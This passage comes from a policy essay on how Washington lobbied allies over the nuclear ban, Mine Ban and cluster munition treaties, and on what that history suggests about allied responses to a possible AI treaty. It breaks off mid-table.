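Five days before the UN nuclear ban talks opened, Norwegian Foreign Minister Espen Barth Eide told parliament that the government had not decided whether to attend. Campaigners in the hall then reported that no Norwegian delegation had appeared, according to *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026). Eide had earlier attributed Norway's absence in 2025 to the heightened threat and the need for unity in NATO, though he still saw value in being present where governments discuss disarmament.

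Russia's war cannot fully explain the change, because Norway and Germany attended in 2022 and 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine. By March 2025, the United States had a different president, Europeans were openly asking whether it would still defend them, and France was offering to discuss protecting them with its own nuclear weapons. It would make sense for governments that doubted the American guarantee to avoid even small gestures against it, although neither Norway nor Germany has given that as its reason.

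Norway's Labour-led government had helped fund the campaign for a ban and, in 2013, hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. Good Authority reported that many campaigners expected a future Labour government to support the treaty. Labour returned to office in 2021, but Norway did not join. The government sent observers to two of the treaty's meetings and then stopped sending them.

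Australia, by contrast, has observed every meeting, and it chose Sharon Claydon, the deputy speaker of its lower house, to attend the Review Conference. The governing Labor Party committed in 2018 to signing and ratifying the treaty and reaffirmed the commitment in July 2026, according to *Deputy Speaker must take Australia to nuclear weapon ban treaty review* (Evans, 2026), a statement by the Australian branch of the main campaign for the ban. Labor has governed since May 2022 but has not signed the treaty. Claydon's constituency, Newcastle, is a possible future base for American submarines that can carry nuclear weapons.

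## How Washington pressed states over the nuclear ban

The United States lobbied against the nuclear ban at three points: before the UN voted in 2016 to open talks, as the treaty opened for signature in 2017, and in 2020, when it was three ratifications short of taking effect. Each time, American officials asked different governments for different things and got very different results.

### The paper of October 2016

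On 17 October 2016, ten days before the vote on opening talks, the US mission to NATO circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial document setting out a government's position. The mission addressed it to NATO members and to the alliance's partners, which then included Sweden and Austria. American officials urged them to vote against the talks, "not to merely abstain", according to *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016). The officials also urged them to stay out of any talks that went ahead, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2016).

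The treaty had not yet been drafted, so the officials worked from a list of possible provisions in a UN working group's report from that summer. They argued that at least nine of these would directly affect America's ability to extend nuclear deterrence to its allies in NATO and Asia, and the allies' ability to operate alongside American forces. *Under Pressure* (2016), a Peace and Health Blog post by Xanthe Hall, gives the fullest public account of the argument. Hall, a German campaigner for the ban, quotes the paper in order to attack it.

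Some of the ban's provisions would have changed everyday military practice. A ban on assistance could put an ally in breach if it helped the Americans plan or train for nuclear use. The United States neither confirms nor denies that a given ship carries nuclear weapons, and it could hardly maintain that policy in the ports of a country legally bound to keep them out. It might also have to stop reassuring allies by flying nuclear-capable bombers near them, such as the B-52s it has flown over South Korea. And because NATO decides by consensus, a member that joined the ban might feel legally bound to block all of the alliance's nuclear cooperation, even if it had never taken part itself.

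The officials concluded that a ban would affect countries that never joined it. The United States relies on other countries' ports, airspace, bases and votes to carry out its nuclear strategy, and American forces would lose some of that help if those countries joined. The officials added that this could begin before the treaty took effect, as signatories acted on their duty not to defeat its purpose. In a comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty*, a reader quotes this passage and objects that a signature cannot override a state's existing treaty obligations. The objection carries little weight for NATO, whose nuclear policy is set out in political declarations rather than in a treaty. American officials could make a similar argument against an AI treaty whose members restricted what American companies sold or trained in their territory.

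The Dutch peace organisation PAX answered the military arguments that same month in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016). It pointed out that the working group had simply compiled every suggestion, and that negotiators would change the list. They did, and the final treaty contains no explicit ban on transit. PAX also noted that Denmark and Iceland, like Norway, already restricted visits by nuclear-capable ships. But it agreed that a ban would delegitimise nuclear deterrence, which was much of what worried Washington. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, wrote in March 2017 that a ban signed by allies could create legal obstacles to operations that support extended deterrence.

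Most of the paper was a warning about what the treaty itself would do. PAX lists one claim circulating at the time that comes closer to a threat, which is that the United States might become less willing to uphold its security commitments.

Every NATO member except the Netherlands voted as Washington had asked. The Dutch abstained and later attended the talks, ignoring both of Washington's requests, and Washington is not known to have penalised them for it. The paper had less effect on NATO's partner countries. Austria and Ireland were among the six countries that proposed the resolution, and Sweden voted for it.

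Hall also describes pressure on governments outside the alliance. At least seven states that voted on every other resolution in the committee were absent for this one, and some of them had voted minutes earlier for a related humanitarian pledge. Some governments had been given to understand that a yes vote might put relationships "under strain", and others privately admitted that they did not want to endanger their NATO applications. Hall is a campaigner, and Russia, France and Britain also lobbied against the resolution, so we can't assume Washington caused each absence. Still, these absences are better evidence of pressure than most of the allies' no votes, because some of the absent states had just shown sympathy for the cause.

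### The warning to Sweden

Sweden had more freedom to choose than a NATO member because it belonged to no military alliance in 2017. That July, it voted to adopt the nuclear ban treaty. Its diplomats said at the time that parts of the text did not satisfy Sweden and that the government would study it further (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2017, *Inquiry into the consequences of a possible Swedish accession*).

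In late August, about three weeks before the treaty opened for signature, US Defense Secretary Jim Mattis wrote to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist. Svenska Dagbladet reported that Mattis warned in the letter that signing would hamper defence cooperation between the two countries, according to The Local's *US Defence Secretary Mattis warned Sweden not to sign anti-nuclear weapons treaty* (2017). Dagens Nyheter reported that he also said signing could endanger cooperation between the countries' defence industries and directly affect Sweden's relationship with NATO, according to Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (2017).

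The US ambassador to NATO, Kay Bailey Hutchison, also warned that signing the ban would cause problems in Sweden's relations with the alliance. Foreign Minister Margot Wallström replied in January 2018 that "we do not care about threats" and that Sweden would make its own assessment, according to Daily Sabah's *Sweden defies US, NATO threats over UN nuclear ban treaty* (2018). NATO's secretary general told Dagens Nyheter that cooperation with Sweden could weaken, according to the Daily Herald. ICAN's *Swedish foreign minister wants to sign the ban* reports similar comments by British and German officials.

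Campaigners replied that Sweden's military cooperation with NATO and the United States involved no nuclear weapons, so the treaty gave no reason to review it. Christopher Ford, who worked on weapons of mass destruction at the US National Security Council in 2017, warned in New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the "Ban"* that some might read the treaty as forbidding its members any security relationship with a country that relies partly on nuclear weapons. That reading is extreme. Austria and Ireland ratified the treaty and remained NATO partners, as Hill notes. The practical risk for Sweden was that Washington would choose to cooperate less.

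The Swedish cabinet was divided over signing the treaty. According to *Sweden's Choice*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, Foreign Minister Wallström believed that Sweden could sign and still meet its defence commitments, Defence Minister Hultqvist reportedly opposed signing, and the prime minister kept quiet. The US defence secretary's letter to Hultqvist therefore reached a minister who could use it in the argument at home, though it may have been addressed to him only because defence ministers normally write to their counterparts.

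In October 2017 Wallström appointed a diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to study the consequences of joining the treaty. Lundin (2019), in *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen*, complained that the treaty did not define which kinds of cooperation it forbade as assistance. He considered how it would look for Sweden to criticise partners whose support it was seeking, and noted that Sweden had cut its forces after the Cold War and needed to be able to receive military help. He found that the negative effects of joining the treaty in its existing form would reinforce one another. ICAN's *A big step backwards* recounts how campaigners attacked his methods.

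Wallström announced on 12 July 2019 that Sweden would not sign the treaty "as it stands now", according to The Local's *Sweden declines to sign UN nuclear ban treaty* (2019). She said it did not clearly define the weapons it covered or its relationship to the NPT. Sweden would seek observer status instead. She also expected parliament to vote against joining, according to New Politics' *Swedish Social Democrats Drift Further Right on Nuclear Ban and the Environment*, which criticised the decision. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the governing parties lacked a majority and that some in the government feared signing would weaken cooperation with NATO.

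Of the three episodes, the Swedish case gives the best evidence that American pressure changed a government's decision. Sweden had voted for the treaty and the press expected it to sign, but it did not sign after Washington warned it of a specific consequence. However, nearly two years passed between Mattis's letter and the decision, and the government had recorded doubts about the text seven weeks before he wrote. Finland, also outside NATO at the time but close to it, never intended to sign, according to Ortengren and Salmi. This suggests that a country near Russia might refuse without a warning, simply because it valued cooperation with the alliance. The most likely effect of the warning to Sweden was to strengthen the position of Swedes who already thought the treaty too risky.

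### The letters of October 2020

By October 2020, 47 states had ratified the nuclear ban treaty, three short of the 50 needed for it to take effect. Washington wrote to governments that had ratified or acceded to the treaty and asked them to withdraw. The Associated Press obtained one of the letters and reported on it in *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times). American officials acknowledged each state's sovereign right to ratify but wrote that "you have made a strategic error". They claimed that all five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia and China, were united with America's NATO allies in opposing the treaty's potential effects.

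The letters went to states that had ratified the ban, which excluded NATO members, Japan and South Korea. The Associated Press did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether they included Thailand, a US treaty ally that had ratified the ban in 2017. The published passages mention no penalty for refusing. Each withdrawal would have delayed the ban's entry into force, but governments would have had to publicly reverse a decision that had usually gone through parliament.

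No state is known to have withdrawn. Every country that had ratified by then was still a party at the end of 2025, according to the list in Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify on 24 October, within days of the press reports, according to SIPRI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons enters into force*. Honduras hosts an American military task force and is one of the Latin American countries covered by the 1947 defence treaty.

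US opposition to the treaty had "spanned across multiple administrations", as a State Department spokesman said in the Washington Examiner's *US calls for UN members to ditch nuclear weapons ban*. The 2016 paper came from the administration of Barack Obama, who had made a world without nuclear weapons one of his aims, and the letters of 2017 and 2020 came from Donald Trump's.

### Pressure or shared interest

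Governments that valued American protection mostly did what Washington wanted, while those that depended on it less mostly ignored the request. One exception is Palau, a Pacific island state whose defence is entirely an American responsibility. It ratified the ban in 2018 and is still a party. Palau had written a ban on nuclear weapons into its first constitution, so the treaty required little of it, as with Thailand and the Philippines.

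The requests also differed in difficulty. Voting no in a UN committee has almost no consequences for an ally, while withdrawing from a ratified treaty is embarrassing for any government. The 2020 letters asking states to withdraw might have failed even with governments that had much closer ties to Washington.

Most allies had decided before the American paper of October 2016 arrived. Arms Control Association's *UN Weighs Nuclear Weapons Ban Talks* (2016) reported in September that Australia, South Korea and many NATO members already opposed negotiations. Australia's ambassador told the UN committee on 17 October, the date on the American paper, that his country's opposition had been "consistent and clear". After the vote, Norway's foreign minister said that his government would not support proposals that weakened NATO, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway votes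 against nuclear disarmament resolution in the UN* (2016). His reasoning was close to the American argument, but a conservative Norwegian government could easily have reached the same view on its own.

It is harder to tell whether US pressure changed Japan's vote. Japan abstained on the working group's report in August and voted no on the October resolution, which is the change Washington had wanted from its allies. But the resolution went further than the report because it opened negotiations, and Japan had its own reasons to vote no. Its government thought a ban would be destabilising and would do nothing about the Asia-Pacific's security problems, as Hirofumi Tosaki explains in a European Leadership Network collection that also contains Ritchie's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

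Voting records can also miss American pressure. An ally that expects Washington's displeasure may never propose joining a treaty, so Washington has no need to write a letter. Washington also applies some pressure in private. It presumably puts most effort into governments it thinks might waver, so the states it pressed hardest were probably not typical. These effects bias estimates of American influence in different directions, and the public record does not show how large any of them is.

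The informative cases are the governments that had some wish to join the nuclear ban. Only two of America's close partners clearly did, and both were divided. The Dutch parliament wanted a ban more than the Dutch government did, and the Swedish foreign minister wanted to sign more than the defence minister did. On AI, allied governments that call for international rules would start closer to Sweden's position in 2017 than to Australia's in 2016, so a warning from Washington could matter more to them. They might also have to consider consequences outside defence. Washington is not known to have threatened Sweden with tariffs over the nuclear ban, but it has since threatened allies with them over their digital laws.

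## Why most allies joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties

The same allies behaved very differently on landmines. In December 1997, 14 of the 16 countries then in NATO signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans all anti-personnel landmines, although President Bill Clinton had announced in September that the United States would not sign. Japan and Australia signed too. Eleven years later, 18 of NATO's 26 members signed a similar ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, although Washington had boycotted the negotiations.

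Both treaties forbid members from helping anyone do what the treaty bans, in nearly the same words as the nuclear ban treaty. A ban on assistance alone is therefore not enough to keep American allies out.

### What Washington wanted in Oslo

The Mine Ban Treaty came out of the Ottawa Process, which Canadian Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy started in October 1996 by challenging governments to agree on a clear ban by the end of 1997. Canada ran the process outside the United Nations and invited only states that said they supported eliminating the weapon. Washington preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision.

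On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final talks in Oslo, the Clinton administration announced that it would take part after all. It wanted an exception for the Korean Peninsula and a change to the definition of an anti-personnel mine, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

The definition mattered because some American anti-tank weapons scattered anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines, which stopped enemy soldiers from clearing a path on foot. The draft treaty allowed "anti-handling devices", which explode when someone tampers with an anti-tank mine, as long as they were attached to that mine or placed under it. American negotiators asked to add the words "or near". The anti-personnel mines in three American systems would then have counted as anti-handling devices and stayed legal. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog'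 on the side of a cow", according to Velin's account of the conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997).

After failing to win an exception for Korea, the US delegation asked to delay some obligations for nine years, which would have let the United States keep mines there while the Pentagon developed alternatives. It also wanted the right to leave the treaty if attacked. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank critical of the American position, says the delegation insisted on its demands as a single package.

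Clinton defended the demands in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul, and needed mines to slow an attack until reinforcements came. He also complained that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but not America's. His description was fair, but the other delegations could reply that the American systems contained antipersonnel mines, the weapon they had come to ban.

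Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the US demands, and Japan also wanted states to be able to defer their obligations. Canadian Prime Minister Jean Chrétien called Clinton to discuss dropping all the demands except the deferral. But the conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, and about a third of the participants were African states, which wanted an immediate ban without exceptions. Some of them were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. Delegates also doubted that a weaker text would bring in Russia or China, so they saw less to gain from accommodating the Americans. The US delegation withdrew its proposals when it saw that it would lose a vote.

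Axworthy said afterwards that the states in favour of a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. The conference adopted the text on 18 September. The treaty permits no reservations, so a government that sympathised with Washington could not sign and opt out of the parts it disliked.

### Why allies signed anyway

For most allies, American protection did not depend on landmines. A European country that gave them up lost a cheap way to slow an invading army, but American troops stayed on its soil and the US nuclear umbrella still covered it. Korea was the main exception, as Clinton's argument showed.

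Governments also had something to gain politically at home by joining. Banning landmines was a popular cause in 1997, unlike banning nuclear weapons in 2017. Diana, Princess of Wales, had campaigned against landmines until her death that August, and in October the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Britain's new Labour government had already announced a national ban in May, keeping an old party pledge. The Mail & Guardian quoted a British diplomat calling the American refusal "very disappointing", but Britain still signed. Canada signed and ratified on 3 December, the day the treaty opened for signature.

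Japan was a less likely member. Its Defense Agency argued that the country needed mines to defend about 7,000 kilometres of sandy beaches against invasion. Officials also cited the alliance, since American forces in Japan might want to use mines if someone invaded. In June 1997 Foreign Minister Yukihiko Ikeda said that the Ottawa Process would be ineffective without the United States and Russia. *Why Japan Signed the Mine Ban Treaty* (Adachi 2005) explains how the government then reversed its position within about four months.

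Washington's late decision to attend the Oslo conference undermined Ikeda's argument for staying away, so Japan went too. After the Americans withdrew, Tokyo at first took their refusal as a reason not to sign. But Keizo Obuchi had replaced Ikeda in a cabinet reshuffle on 11 September. On 19 September, the day after the conference adopted the treaty, Obuchi told reporters that Japan could not sensibly help clear mines in Cambodia while approving their use at home (*Obuchi favors signing of land mine ban treaty*, The Japan Times, 1997).

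Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto was already sympathetic. In June, when lawmakers brought him a petition signed by 385 members of parliament, he had asked the Defense Agency to show why Japan could not defend itself without mines, and its answer did not satisfy him. The agency now set conditions for signing that amounted to a refusal, including 7,000 more soldiers and a five-year postponement. It gave way on 21 October. Its chief, Fumio Kyuma, found it harder to hold out because he belonged to the party faction that Obuchi led.

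Kyuma still asked for money for alternative weapons and consultation with the United States. By then, according to Adachi, Washington had informally told Tokyo that it would accept whatever Japan decided. The Japan Times' *U.S. land mines in Japan discussed before treaty's signing* (1997) reports that officials from both countries met in Tokyo in early November and reconfirmed their shared view that the treaty did not cover mines held by foreign forces on a member's territory. Japan signed on 3 December and ratified on 30 September 1998.

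Japan therefore made the decision with Washington's consent, so its case is weaker evidence of defiance. Clinton also opposed the treaty only mildly. He said he wished he could sign, expressed sympathy for the governments that would, and set dates for phasing out American mines. The Mine Ban Treaty shows that allies will join a treaty that the United States stays out of. It provides less evidence of how they would respond if an American president actively campaigned against a treaty, as the present administration might do over AI.

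### The allies that stayed out or waited

South Korea has never joined the landmine treaty. Mines along its border with the North are part of the plan for defending Seoul, and the United States kept for use in Korea another 1.2 million older mines that do not self-destruct, according to Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign for the ban. In 2014 President Barack Obama brought American policy closer to the treaty everywhere except the Korean peninsula. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2016), the White House said its commitment to defend South Korea ruled out a change there.

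South Korea was in much the same position on mines as Japan or Germany on nuclear weapons, because the mine ban treaty would have banned part of its actual defence. Both Seoul and Washington wanted to keep the mines, so this case can't show which government's wishes determined South Korea's decision.

Washington's preferences seem to have mattered little to the other countries that joined the landmine treaty late. Türkiye, the only NATO member besides the United States that did not sign in 1997, joined in 2003, and its rival Greece ratified at the same time. Finland went to Oslo as an observer and asked for much more time to destroy stockpiles. It did not join until 2012, although it belonged to no alliance and had no American guarantee to protect. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until December 2012. From then until 2025, the United States was the only NATO member outside the treaty.

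### How allies kept operating with American forces

After allies joined, their soldiers still had to serve with American forces that owned mines and might use them. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members from assisting with banned activities but does not specify whether sharing a headquarters or refuelling an aircraft would count, so members declared how they understood the word "assist".

When Canada ratified the Mine Ban Treaty, it stated that "mere participation" in an operation with non-members was not assistance, which the treaty prohibits. It then gave its soldiers more specific orders, which Landmine Monitor's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009) reproduces. Canadians may not lay mines, help to plan their use or ask anyone else to use them, even indirectly. Canada will not accept rules of engagement that let a combined force use mines, and no force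 under Canadian command may use them. But the United States may plan for and use mines with its own troops for national purposes, and Canada can stay in the operation.

Other governments interpreted the ban on assistance differently. Australia declared that "assist" meant only direct physical participation, so its soldiers could guard Americans who were laying mines. New Zealand said this would break its law. Norwegian troops may shelter behind an existing minefield but may not strengthen it. Brazil, which has no comparable need to fight alongside American forces, took the strictest view and considered a joint operation illegal if a treaty member gained a direct military benefit from someone else's mines. By 2009, 43 members had declared that they would not help plan or carry out mine use in joint operations.

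The United States also stored its mines in allied countries. In early 2002 it had about 123,000 anti-personnel mines in Norway, 115,000 in Japan, 112,000 in Germany and 10,000 at Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, according to Landmine Monitor's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002). Article 4 of the landmine treaty requires each member to destroy, within four years, all stockpiled mines that it owns or possesses or that are under its "jurisdiction or control". Germany, Japan and Britain said that the American mines were not under their jurisdiction or control, so they did not destroy them. Norway agreed with Washington that the mines there would be removed by 1 March 2003, Norway's treaty deadline. Landmine Monitor's 2009 list shows the mines in Norway as removed, along with American mines in Italy and Spain.

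The Mine Ban Treaty requires members to destroy stockpiled mines under their "jurisdiction or control." Germany and Japan argued that American mines stored at US bases on their soil fell outside this requirement, and the wording helped several allies avoid a dispute over American bases. The same argument would not work under the nuclear ban treaty, which prohibits members from allowing nuclear weapons to be stationed anywhere in their territory.

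Members also disagreed over transit. France, Italy, Spain and Denmark thought the treaty barred foreign forces from carrying mines across their territory, while Canada, Germany, Japan and Norway thought it did not. The question had come up in 1999, when US Army engineers took mines to Albania for possible use in the Kosovo war. Most of the American units deployed from bases in Germany, which was already a member.

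In 2004 the chairs of a treaty committee proposed a list of acts that members should avoid in joint operations. Japan objected that "a certain degree of abstraction is indispensable" if countries in different situations were to share a treaty. Germany said it saw no merit in defining standards it knew it could not meet, because its agreements on foreign troops limited its jurisdiction over them. Both governments preferred the ambiguity, which let them remain members without confronting Washington but also meant that allied territory could still support American mine warfare to some extent.

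### The interoperability clause of 2008

States that wanted to ban cluster munitions negotiated the treaty in 2007 and 2008 through the Oslo Process. This time many allies wanted more than national declarations to protect their soldiers from prosecution. A soldier who called for American air support in Afghanistan, for instance, might have no say in which bomb the pilot dropped.

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, its interoperability clause, lets members take part in military cooperation and operations with non-members that might use the banned weapons, despite the convention's general prohibitions. Members still may not use, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is exclusively theirs. The article also requires members to urge non-members to join and to make their best efforts to discourage use of the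 weapon.

The United States did not attend the negotiations, even as an observer, but it pressed its allies over joint operations and American bases. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, says that joint operations, or "interoperability", was almost the last issue settled at the final conference in Dublin in May 2008. Diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published show how much Washington did to influence the outcome on this issue, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011).

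Some of the cables date from November 2008, after the conference had adopted the text but before the treaty opened for signature on 3 December, so they can't show how Article 21 got into the treaty, but they show what Washington wanted from it. In one cable, the US State Department (2008) acknowledged that many allies would sign and worried that they might then restrict American storage, transit or combined operations. It told embassies to stress the importance of consulting Washington before taking any step that would affect military cooperation. In another cable, the State Department (2008) warned that a narrow reading of Article 21 could have "consequences" for future NATO operations, and told diplomats to seek confirmation that host governments did not read it that way. Washington approached Canada separately and was already consulting Britain and Japan.

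Washington had thus largely accepted that its allies would join and was trying to limit what membership would change. It went further with Afghanistan and tried to stop it from signing. Afghanistan signed anyway, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2010), the international campaign against the weapon. The Afghan government was not a treaty ally, but it depended on American troops for its survival, more than any NATO member did.

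It is hard to say how much Washington influenced Article 21. Allied governments had their own soldiers to protect and would probably have asked for a similar clause without American encouragement. But US lobbying gave them another reason to insist on it, and Washington got most of what it wanted without signing the treaty.

Campaigners opposed Article 21 before and after its adoption. In a May 2008 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic called proposals to weaken the ban on assistance "unacceptable and unnecessary". They argued that members of the Mine Ban Treaty had already found practical ways to work with non-members, and that states could settle any doubts by recording a shared understanding of "assist". Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor later objected on legal grounds that the convention cannot sensibly require members to discourage cluster munitions and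 also let them help others use the weapons in joint operations. Campaigners read Article 21 as allowing members to take part in joint operations but not to assist with banned acts, while some governments read it more loosely.

As critics say, allies had managed without such a clause for a decade, but they had relied on inconsistent declarations, some of which, like Australia's, left little of the ban on assistance intact. A clause in the treaty gives soldiers more certainty, and some allies might not have joined without it. Its main weakness is that it also reduces the pressure on non-members to change their behaviour.

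Even with the clause, Greece, Türkiye, Poland, Romania, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and South Korea did not sign. Each had a difficult neighbour or a border to defend, while most allies that felt safer joined. Washington is not known to have penalised any ally for joining either treaty.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, as Liang reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (2025). They said security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, according to Kyiv Independent's *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. Finland, a NATO member since 2023, also moved to leave, citing the same kind of threat. All five submitted notices of withdrawal,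 on dates listed in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

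*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the Mine Ban Treaty has lost more members than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had left the Convention on Cluster Munitions earlier, in March 2025.

Four of the five now intend to acquire anti-personnel mines. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire them. A commentary on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, suggests that the withdrawals mainly signalled resolve and added little to the countries' defences. That may have been true of the original decisions, but Poland's planned purchase is far too large to be only a signal.

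Russia's behaviour explains these decisions better than American policy does. The United States was outside the treaty both when the five countries joined and when they left, and none of them cited American wishes as a reason. Russia's behaviour had changed in between. An ally can therefore accept or reject a treaty because of its own security needs, whatever Washington thinks.

Besides the Russian threat, the same doubts about American protection may have influenced the ministers, who acted in the month that Norway and Germany stayed away from the nuclear ban meeting. Countries that expect less help have more reason to want every weapon they can get. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so governments can weigh similar dangers differently.

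The treaty's rules also encouraged governments that feared a Russian attack to leave before one began. Withdrawal takes six months' notice, and a member that is at war when the notice ends remains bound until the war is over. The American delegation had wanted a right to withdraw during a war. Ukraine, which could not withdraw while fighting Russia, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines. The treaty still has 162 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO.

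### Four treaties compared

Most American allies also joined the International Criminal Court over US objections. A 2002 US law cut off military aid to many of the court's members but exempted NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and several other allies. Since 2025 Washington has instead imposed sanctions on individual court officials, including judges from France and Canada.

| Treaty | Does it ban what the American guarantee rests on? | Could cooperation with the US continue? | Did Washington punish allies for joining? |
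| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Yes, for allies under the nuclear umbrella | Conventional cooperation probably could; nuclear cooperation could not | No known case, but no ally under the umbrella has joined |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | No, except partly in South Korea | Yes, through national declarations and arrangements for American mines | No known case |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | No, for most allies | Yes, under Article 21 | No known case |
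| International Criminal Court (1998) | No | Yes | The 2002 aid cuts exempted major allies; later sanctions hit individual officials |

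## How fear of losing American protection works

Washington withdrew its protection from New Zealand over its ban on nuclear ships, but no ally is known to have lost American protection for joining a treaty. Fear of losing it can still keep an ally from joining one.

### Abandonment and entrapment

The usual account of this fear comes from Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), which argues that members of an alliance worry about both abandonment, where an ally fails to do what it promised, and entrapment, where an ally drags them into a conflict over interests they don't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A country that supports its protector in every dispute gives it less reason to leave, but is more likely to end up in its protector's wars.

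Many allies faced this problem after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Germany let American forces use its bases but did not join the war. In late April Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the Iranians were humiliating the United States in negotiations. Days later the Pentagon announced it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, and a senior official said the president was "rightly reacting to these counterproductive remarks", according to Military Times' *US withdrawing 5,000 troops from Germany, US officials say* (2026).

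Snyder noted that a protector has more bargaining power over an ally when its commitment to defend that ally is weak and ambiguous, because it can then threaten to stay out of a fight. The loose wording of American defence treaties gives Washington some of this power.

Snyder did not think the fear of abandonment was strong in the NATO of the 1980s. Because there were only two superpowers, the United States had to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe however its allies behaved, so they could quarrel with Washington at little risk. In 1982, for example, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed companies that defied American sanctions to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. President Ronald Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, and American troops stayed in Europe.

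The fear was greater before 1914 than during the Cold War, because there were several great powers and each could change partners. Snyder's *Alliance politics* examines 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from before 1914. Today's position is somewhere between those two periods. China is now Washington's main rival, so Washington needs Japan more than it did in 1984 and can more easily imagine doing without Europe.

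### From a demand to a decision

In linkage, Washington uses this fear to influence a particular decision. It states a demand and says or implies what might happen if the ally refuses. The ally judges whether Washington would follow through, and then gives in, bargains or refuses.

South Korea faced a similar penalty in August 2026, but without a warning. Seoul had refused to help the United States over Iran. Trump ordered the Pentagon to reduce the two countries' main summer exercise the day before it was due to start (CBS News, *Trump orders scale-back of military exercises with South Korea*, 2026). South Korean ministries learned of the order only after he had posted it online (Korea JoongAng Daily, *How Trump's order to scale back drills complicates Seoul's wartime command bid*). The exercise ended six days early, without its second phase, a simulated counteroffensive against North Korea.

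Trump also said the drills were expensive and sent North Korea a hostile signal. Truthout's *Progressives Shouldn’t Call on Trump to Restore Military Exercises in Korea*, an opinion article that opposes the American military presence there, interprets the cut as pressure on Seoul over Iran and the $350 billion of investment it had promised in a trade deal. When a president gives several reasons, an ally can't be sure which concession would satisfy him, which makes linkage less effective.

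Seoul's public response was mild. President Lee Jae Myung stressed the importance of the alliance (Associated Press, *S. Korea stresses US alliance amid confusion over Trump drill cut*, 2026). His government also praised Trump's "friendly relationship" with the North Korean leader (Rowe, *South Korea praises 'friendly relationship' between Trump and Kim Jong Un*, 2026), but neither statement made a concession on Iran.

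The closest thing to such a threat over technology came in September 2024, when JD Vance, then a candidate for vice-president, suggested in an interview that American support for NATO should depend on Europe respecting free speech. He was complaining about how the European Union treated X, Elon Musk's social media platform. Washington is not known to have made troops or nuclear protection conditional on an ally's AI policy since then, but an ally considering an AI treaty could reasonably take Vance's remark as a warning.

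An ally that thought the American threat was probably empty would still have to estimate how much joining changed its chances of losing protection. Suppose it put the risk over the next ten years at 5 per cent if it stayed out and 6 per cent if it joined. The expected loss from joining would then be one hundredth of the value it placed on American protection. If it valued protection at more than a hundred times the benefits of the treaty, it would stay out.

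Japan might well make that judgement about a treaty requiring countries to report AI incidents. American help could decide whether Japan survived a war with China, while the treaty would bring it modest benefits, some of which it would get even if only other countries joined. But if Japan thought the risk of losing American protection was 5 per cent whether or not it joined, it would have no security reason to stay out, however much it valued that protection.

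### What each ally has to lose

The four cases differ in how many American troops they host, what they fear and whether anything could replace American protection.

| | US troops, 2026 | Nuclear arrangements | Main threat | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European NATO members | About 80,000 | US bombs at European bases; joint planning in NATO | Russia | French and British nuclear forces, larger European armies |
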